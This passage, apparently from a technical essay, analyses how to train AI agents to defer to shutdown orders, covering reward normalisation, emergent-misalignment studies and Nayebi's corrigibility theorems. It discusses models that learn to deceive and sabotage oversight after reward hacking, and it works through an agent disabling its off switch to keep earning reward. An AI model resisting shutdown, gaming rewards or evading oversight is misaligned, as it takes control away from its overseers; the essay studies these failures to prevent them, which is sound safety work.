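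Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Separation alone can't explain these gains, because each round added new data, and the researchers wrote attack prompts for the last two. In a fairer test, the researchers used the first round's responses with a single overall ranking. Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate rankings. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable one.

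An adjustable weight directly addresses the problem of other rewards outweighing deference. When the workshop robot got better at tidying and stopped obeying, a rule like this would have raised the deference weight until the robot obeyed often enough. However, the limit applies to an average, so a model could stay under it and still ignore the most important order. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee more.

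The weight is also used only during training, so engineers can't turn it up in the finished model as they could in Byrnes's design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) partly restores this control. It leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

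Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models were separate networks, but both started from the same pretrained model, LLaMA-7B. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied how shared pretraining affects an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same thing. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the same data. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

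The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on unusual responses, the kind a language model produces when it is optimized for a high score. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. In one test, reward models selected the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the original language model. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pretraining.

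Even in the more varied ensembles, all five reward models rated lists and long summaries too highly, so averaging their scores didn't prevent reinforcement learning from producing more of both. After training, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the human data, and summaries doubled in length.

Value heads on shared layers have even more in common than reward models that share only their pretraining. A deference head and a task head may well make different mistakes, because they estimate different rewards, while the reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same one. But if the shared features don't distinguish a real shutdown order from one quoted in a story, every head that depends on that distinction will be wrong, and an observer won't be able to detect the error by checking whether those heads agree.

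### Adding rewards before or after normalising

Some newer systems do give a language model a critic with several heads. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) has one head for each human preference and calculates a separate advantage from each. Many others have dropped the critic altogether. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's total reward $r_j$ with the rest of the group:

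$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This needs no value function. An engineer can record the rewards that each response received, but there are no predictions to inspect.

Adding the rewards first also discards information. Suppose a user tells an assistant to stop editing a file, and training samples four responses:

| Response | Task reward | Deference reward | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
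|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the edit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Finishes it another way | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Stops | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Carries on and breaks the file | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

In the fourth column, obeying the order is reinforced exactly as much as disobeying it to finish the job. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general that GRPO's signal depends only on the total reward, regardless of the mix of rewards that produced it.

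The last column follows *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalises each reward within the group before adding them. (*GDPO* then rescales the results across the whole batch, which the table omits.) Under this method, stopping gets more encouragement because only one response in four did it. Separate normalisation doesn't always break the tie. Without the fourth response, the two rewards would be exact opposites and every advantage would be zero, unless the designer gave them different weights.

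In five training runs, a small model learning to use software tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It put 80.7% of its answers in the correct format with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, so it had learned only from the accuracy reward.

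Liu and colleagues found that weights do not reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn. They trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to be brief, and correctness dropped at first. Halving the weight on brevity made little difference. Giving the brevity reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on hard competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

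A designer could likewise give the task reward only when the model has obeyed, so that good work could never make up for disobedience. But the task head would then predict rewards that partly depend on obedience, so removing the deference head would no longer remove all of deference's influence.

Normalising also affects a drive that the model already satisfies. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to ignore rewards that vary little, and in a mostly obedient model the deference reward hardly varies. Normalising each reward separately helps. If seven of the eight responses in a group obey, the disobedient one gets a deference advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. If all eight obey, the deference reward contributes nothing, as *What to Edit Next* (2026) points out for its own rewards. Training on other rewards could then make disobedience more likely, and the deference reward wouldn't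 counter this until a sampled response disobeyed. It would then correct the problem as long as the prompts included orders. Without orders, the deference reward contributes nothing, which also limited the remedies for gradient conflict.

In long conversations, GDPO sums a reward over all the turns before normalising it, so the result doesn't show which turn earned or lost the reward. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises this objection in work on agents that care for people with dementia.

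One method separates part of the policy too. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a language model with several output heads and combines them when it answers. It compares this with PPO on a single summed reward:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
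| Separate output heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

With the summed reward, helpfulness rose while honesty and truthfulness fell below their starting levels. Deference could also fall if its reward were added to the sum. The heads probably explain only part of the difference, because the model with separate heads learned directly from comparisons, without PPO, and two other methods of that kind also improved all three scores.

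### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

Most of these methods still train one set of policy weights on every reward. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that changing those weights for one task can alter a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

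In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this and got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 27% and 35% of the time.

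Those models copied example answers, but reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and returned only a number. The result most relevant to deference comes from models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They passed the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that removing a model's refusals in a narrow area could also cause misalignment elsewhere.

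Researchers disagree about the cause, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open. Wang and colleagues think narrow training strengthens a character the model learned from its original training text. They found an internal feature that responds to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that such training also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. If deference depends on those features, training on almost any bad advice could weaken it.

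Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that narrow fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They calculated this on averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise. Models that they only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. If they are right, deference would weaken most in situations that resemble the narrow training.

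A model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, achieved this by penalizing changes to the model's output, but the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data better. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on the same work, reports that the model reverted to broad misalignment when training continued without the penalty.

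### An intact head and a changed policy

Suppose the workshop robot runs on a language model with a separate deference head. For a week, its owner fine-tunes the policy to write stock reports that hide missing tools. Nobody gives the robot an order during that week, and the engineers have frozen the critic, so the deference head still assigns 5.0 to stopping and 0.0 to carrying on. But the policy may have become less likely to stop, because the same weights produce both the reports and the responses to orders. As with habit, the deference head's values would not reveal the change.

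The engineers could sample several responses to each order and use the intact head to reject the disobedient ones, much as Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among summaries. This would fail if none of the samples obeyed. Sampling more responses would make an obedient one more likely to appear, but would also give the head more chances to approve a bad one by mistake.

The experiments on emergent misalignment make this failure plausible but don't show that it would happen. Those models had no separate critic for each drive, and no deference reward kept training the policy alongside the narrow task. The tests mostly measured malicious or illegal suggestions, which a model could make while still stopping when asked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as response length.

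The damage may also be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. If so few examples are enough, continuing the deference reward during the narrow training might prevent the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* gives some reason for caution, because its models seemed to recover just as quickly until the researchers evened out the response lengths.

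Researchers could test this by training a language model with a separate deference head until it reliably obeys orders to stop. They would then freeze the critic and fine-tune two copies of the policy, one on insecure code alone and the other on the same code mixed with occasional orders to stop and deference rewards. Finally, they would count how many new orders each copy obeyed. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model would be more likely to disobey an order to stop writing code than an order to stop booking a flight, so the test should include both.

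## Nayebi's corrigible agent with deference ranked first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University calculates how much weight deference needs so that an agent's other rewards can't outweigh it. Developers who add a deference reward to a language model's training have to guess this weight. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, ranks deference first, and proves that the best policy for a single decision is always to ask before acting. The proof for a series of decisions works only for an agent that hardly looks ahead.

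### Five criteria and an off switch

Nayebi starts from a definition of corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent

1. shuts down when someone asks it to;
2. doesn't stop people from pressing its off switch;
3. doesn't press the switch itself or cause anyone else to press it;
4. ensures that any agents it builds also accept shutdown;
5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

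Soares and colleagues tried to meet these criteria by adjusting an agent's utility function, but at best they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait for permission. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

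Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to the person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and blocks a bad plan, asking is worth $\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 2$, so the robot asks. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, asking is worth $2 - 3p$, so the robot acts without asking when the person is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

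They also show that the robot's incentive to ask shrinks to nothing as it becomes certain of the plan's value. In this design, the robot defers only while it has something to find out, so learning weakens deference even if nothing goes wrong. In a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi adds that such a robot might tamper with the evidence, for example by drugging people so they report being satisfied.

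### Five scores and their weights

Nayebi's agent gets a reward for asking, no matter what it knows about the plan. It plays a version of the game in which neither side sees everything and the agent can also send messages. Nayebi leaves the exact weights to the designer, so the weights below are only an example.

| Head | Score in one round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking and waiting, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off | 8 |
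| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if the agent disables it | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action has no lasting side effects, down to −1 if it has large ones | 3 |
| Task | Between $-B$ and $B$, depending on the result | 1 |

Nayebi calls these utility heads. Each one scores the current round, so it is a reward rather than a prediction of future reward. In a one-round game, the two are the same.

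For the low-impact score, the designer lists side goals, such as keeping the power supply working, and the agent loses points if its action changes the expected score on them. The July 2025 version compared the world after the action with the world before it, which could penalise the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. The February 2026 version compares the world after the action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It also adds a side goal of leaving the agent's own scores and weights unchanged. The penalty covers changes in either direction, so the agent also loses points if it prevents a change that people were about to make.

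The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. The weights must be in descending order and meet three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the mildest penalty that the low-impact head ever gives. With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, the right-hand sides are 6.5, 2.5 and 2, so the weights 8, 4 and 3 are large enough. These conditions ensure that the right choice scores higher than the wrong one even in the worst case:

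| Choice | Lowest total for the right choice | Highest total for the wrong choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, or act without asking | 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | −8 + 4 + 1 = −3 | $\Delta_1 = 3$ |
| Tell the truth, or lie | 8 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 8 | 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 | $\Delta_2 = 3$ |
| Avoid side effects, or cause them | 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 | 8 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 10 | $\Delta_3 = 1$ |

In the first row, a robot that asks permission but lies, causes lasting damage and fails at its task still scores 0, while one that does everything else perfectly but acts without asking scores −3. Replacing every action taken without asking with a request therefore always improves a policy, so the best policy never acts without asking. Nayebi applies the same argument to lies and then to side effects.

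This works only because the task score has an upper limit. The workshop robot's growing task value eventually outweighed deference, but in Nayebi's game even a perfect result adds only 1 to the total. The third condition can be demanding, since $\alpha_4$ has to be more than 20 times $\alpha_5$ if the mildest side effect subtracts 0.1 instead of 1. The weight of 7 on switch access appears in none of the conditions because, in a single round, the agent can disable the switch only by acting without asking, which the deference score already rules out.

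The deference score rewards the agent for asking the person but not for obeying the answer. If the person says no, the agent shuts off automatically under the rules of the game. A real robot could ask, be told no and carry on anyway, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

A corrigible agent also isn't necessarily useful. In Nayebi's example, a plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything, so the agent asks for permission, gets it and does harm. The agent's work has a non-negative expected value if the overseer always blocks plans that are worse than shutdown and if shutdown does no harm on average.

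### Errors in the scores

A trained agent will have imperfect heads and won't always find the best action. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest possible error in the learned total, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

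The agent fails if it acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or causes side effects. With margins of 3, 3 and 1, the first bracket is 5/3. If both errors are 0.05, the second is 0.25, and the chance of failure is at most about 42%. Side effects account for most of that bound. The bound for acting without asking or switching itself off is $0.25/3$, or about 8%.

The proof is looser than it needs to be. It measures the planning error against the true scores, so that error already includes any harm from planning with wrong scores. If engineers measured it against the learned scores, which are the ones they have, the same argument would work with a 2 in place of the 4, and the overall bound would fall to 0.25.

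Even so, a model error of 0.05 is hard to achieve. The five weights add up to 23, so keeping the total error within 0.05 in every case requires each head to be accurate to about 0.002. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because the errors would grow by the same factor as the margins.

The theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* needs a limit on the largest error. Even in the November 2025 revision, the abstract refers instead to heads learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average and sounds easier to meet. Suppose the deference head is right except in one situation in 10,000, where it gives +1 instead of −1 for acting without asking. Its mean-squared error is only $4/10{,}000 = 0.0004$. But in that situation the total is wrong by 16, and the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. Asking and acting would then get the same deference score,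 and the other scores would determine what the robot does.

For a deference head, the exception would probably be an unusual order, of a kind rarely seen in training. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about such new situations. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have done best in training. If the agent also looks far enough ahead, then in a new situation it is at least as likely to have learned a reward that counts against shutdown as one that favours it. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, because training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others. Even so, a low average error isn't enough to rule out the problem.

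### What separate scores add to a single total

Nayebi also proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five criteria in every environment of a certain kind. This is puzzling because Nayebi's agent adds up its five scores into a single stream of reward. In the February 2026 version, Nayebi acknowledges that the combination is linear but argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the problem.

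The weights can't be the whole explanation, because the impossibility proof depends on an action that Nayebi's one-round game lacks. That action replaces all the agent's later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any real reward, and a one-round game has no later rewards to replace. If the game had many rounds and included the action, the proof would apply to the weighted sum. With the example weights, the highest real total is 13 and the lowest is −23. An agent that could replace its later totals with 27 would gain 14 per round, or 126 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and it could lose at most 36 in the round when it tampered.

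The one-round guarantee comes from the weights and the limit on each score. A merged critic that learned the same total perfectly would make the same choices.

Separate scores become useful when learning is imperfect. Whether the robot asked is a fact about its own action, so a few lines of code can score it exactly, and the deference head needs no training. Engineers can clip the outputs of the other four heads to their allowed ranges. If they raise the deference weight from 8 to 11, asking scores at least $11 - 7 - 4 - 3 - 1 = -4$, and acting without asking scores at most $-11 + 4 + 1 = -6$. Asking therefore scores higher even if all four learned heads are completely wrong.

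If a robot chooses directly from the separate scores, one round at a time, neither drift nor outweighing could stop it from asking. A merged critic can't give this protection, because one drive's share of a single number can't be clipped. An observer could also recalculate the robot's choices without the deference score to see how often it would have gone ahead without permission. A rise in that rate would be a warning that the other drives favored going ahead more strongly, even though the robot still asked every time.

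### More than one round

Nayebi extends the result to agents that make a series of decisions and maximise the discounted sum of the weighted scores. Agents they build must inherit the same five scores, which is meant to satisfy the fourth criterion. Every margin must now be larger than

$$\frac{2\,B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

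because changing one action could change everything that happens later, and the proof allows for the worst case.

This condition requires a very small discount factor. The third margin is always less than $\alpha_4$. Since the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, so the third margin must be greater than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. That is possible only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Adding the condition on the first margin lowers the limit to 1/11, and for the example weights it is 1/47. Even the short-sighted homeostatic agents of Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5.

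The July 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues in its appendix that any discount factor below 1/3 can work when $c_{\min} = -1$, because raising $\alpha_4$ increases the third margin faster than the quantity that margin must exceed. But the calculation leaves out that the three larger weights have to rise too, since $\alpha_4$ must stay below them.

For higher discount factors, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping the task score doesn't help, since the limit of 1/11 holds even when that score is close to zero. Clipping the total to the range $-K$ to $K$ would cap the margins at $2K$, so the proof would still need a discount factor below 1/2. The February 2026 version keeps the original condition on the margins.

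Without the restriction, the result can fail. Suppose a person is about to switch the robot off, and the truthfulness and task scores are the same whatever the robot does. If it asks and accepts shutdown, it earns 8 for deference and nothing afterward. If it disables the switch, it loses 8 for acting without asking, 7 for switch access and up to 3 for side effects. But in every later round, it can earn 8 by asking a person who can no longer stop it. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards are worth $8 \times 9 = 72$, for a total of 54 after the losses. Disabling the switch is the better choice when the discount factor exceeds about 0.76. As in Hudson's grids, the deference reward gives the agent a reason to do something its designers didn't want.

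The bound on failure also gets worse with every round:

$$\Pr(\text{failure in } T \text{ rounds}) \le \left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right) C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

where $C$ depends on how far the margins exceed the required minimum. With the example weights and a discount factor of 0.02, each extra round multiplies the last term of the sum by 50. After only three rounds, both errors have to be below about 4.5 millionths for the bound to be less than 1. The reason is that a late failure hardly affects the discounted total, so an agent can score almost perfectly and still fail later on.

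Two further guarantees for many rounds are weak. Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control as a number from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds, even if the agent never fails, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this number passing 0.5 is at most 98.8%. The guarantee that people will be better off than if they had shut the agent down immediately requires every safe round to earn the highest possible task score, with no error.

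A different use of the separate heads would work better. Engineers could apply the four safety scores only to the current step and give a long horizon to the task head alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, future task reward could add up to 100, so they would divide its weight by 100. The one-round margins would then hold at every step, and the robot would gain no deference value from staying on. Separate heads have an advantage here because no merged critic with a single discount factor could learn this total. But checking one step at a time can miss slow changes. The robot might keep asking permission for jobs that gradually take it to parts of the building where nobody can reach it.

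### Ranking without weights

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, rank rewards without using weights. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Their agent learns one Q-function per reward. If deference comes first, it keeps only the actions whose deference value is close to the best:

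$$A_1 = \{a : Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_b Q_1(s,b) - \tau\}$$

It then compares the task values of the actions in $A_1$, and so on down the list. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how close two values must be to count as a tie.

Under this rule, no increase in the value of tidying can outweigh deference. The rule also avoids the "illusion of control" that made summed Q-learning agents wait forever. The deference head can be trained on the assumption that the agent will next take one of the actions that head rates best, because the agent first narrows its options to those actions and uses each lower-ranked head only to choose among what remains.

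The tolerance is hard to choose. The robot described earlier had a deference value of 9.0 for complying with an order and 8.9 for ignoring it, and its task head gave ignoring it the higher value. With a tolerance of 0.05 the robot complies, but with a tolerance of 0.2 the two deference values count as a tie, so the task values determine the action and the robot ignores the order. A very small tolerance causes trouble when nobody has given an order. If noise makes the deference value of one action 3.02 and that of all the others 3.00 or less, a robot with a tolerance of 0.01 takes that action regardless of the task values.

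The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the noise but smaller than any difference that matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under some other conditions, their agent learns the right policy if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' values. They admit that nobody can generally know that difference in advance. For any other tolerance, they prove that the agent's eventual shortfall on the top-ranked reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 20 units, equal to four ignored orders at 5 units each.

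Their agent has to keep trying every action while it learns, so it isn't safe during training. The ranking also doesn't stop the deference head from drifting. If that head's value for ignoring an order rises too far, the lower-ranked heads can't correct the choice. Ranking also makes a flawed deference reward more damaging. A robot rewarded for each order it accepts would give up all its tidying to provoke one more order, whereas under a weighted sum the lost task reward might stop it.

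Skalse and colleagues also have a version for agents with a policy network. It improves the policy on the second reward while requiring the first to stay close to the level it has already reached, and it raises the first reward's weight whenever the policy falls short of that level. This resembles the adjustable weight that Dai and colleagues used for harmlessness, and it again merges the drives in one set of policy parameters.

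### From theorems to trained agents

In July 2025, Nayebi suggested how to build each of the five heads for a language model. The deference head would use the probability that the model ends its reply, and the truthfulness head would check statements against retrieved documents. The switch-access head would estimate how much the model's output affects people's ability to stop it, and the low-impact head would measure changes in the model's internal representations. The ordinary reward from human feedback would become the task score.

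Because the proposed deference head comes directly from the policy, its score would drop if training on something else made the model less likely to stop. A frozen critic would miss that change. But the head measures whether the model stops, not whether it stops because someone asked, so a model could raise its score by ending every reply early. Log-probabilities also have no lower limit, so engineers would have to clip them before the theorem could apply. The February 2026 version drops these suggestions. It says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves learning the heads to future work.

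Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the five scores. No program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also decide whether any computer program will ever stop, which is impossible. Nayebi therefore recommends testing the agent repeatedly over a limited number of steps. The test in the proof runs the agent many times and passes it as safe if its estimated failure rate is below one in four. An agent that disobeyed in a tenth of its runs would normally pass, so a useful audit would need a much stricter limit.

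Other researchers have tried to make agents corrigible without separate heads. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises a single utility function. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of non-hostile environments and demonstrates it in simulations. The resulting agent also has a reason to protect the main parts of the layer. Hudson's method can make nearly any single goal corrigible and is meant to do so without reducing performance. Separate heads therefore aren't the only possible basis for corrigibility, although they may make it easier to inspect and repair.

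Nobody appears to have trained an agent with a separate value head for deference. Hudson's experiments come close, but the reward for accepting updates was part of a single total reward. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues propose training agents to have no preference about how long they stay switched on. The agent plays a series of short episodes that it cannot tell apart, and it earns less reward for choosing an episode length it has already chosen. It should learn to pursue its task well at any length while choosing between lengths at random. This training targets shutdown directly, but the agent has no separate deference value for an observer to read.

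Training a deference head would require many realistic shutdown requests, including some in the middle of long tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is a possible source, because it turns existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests.
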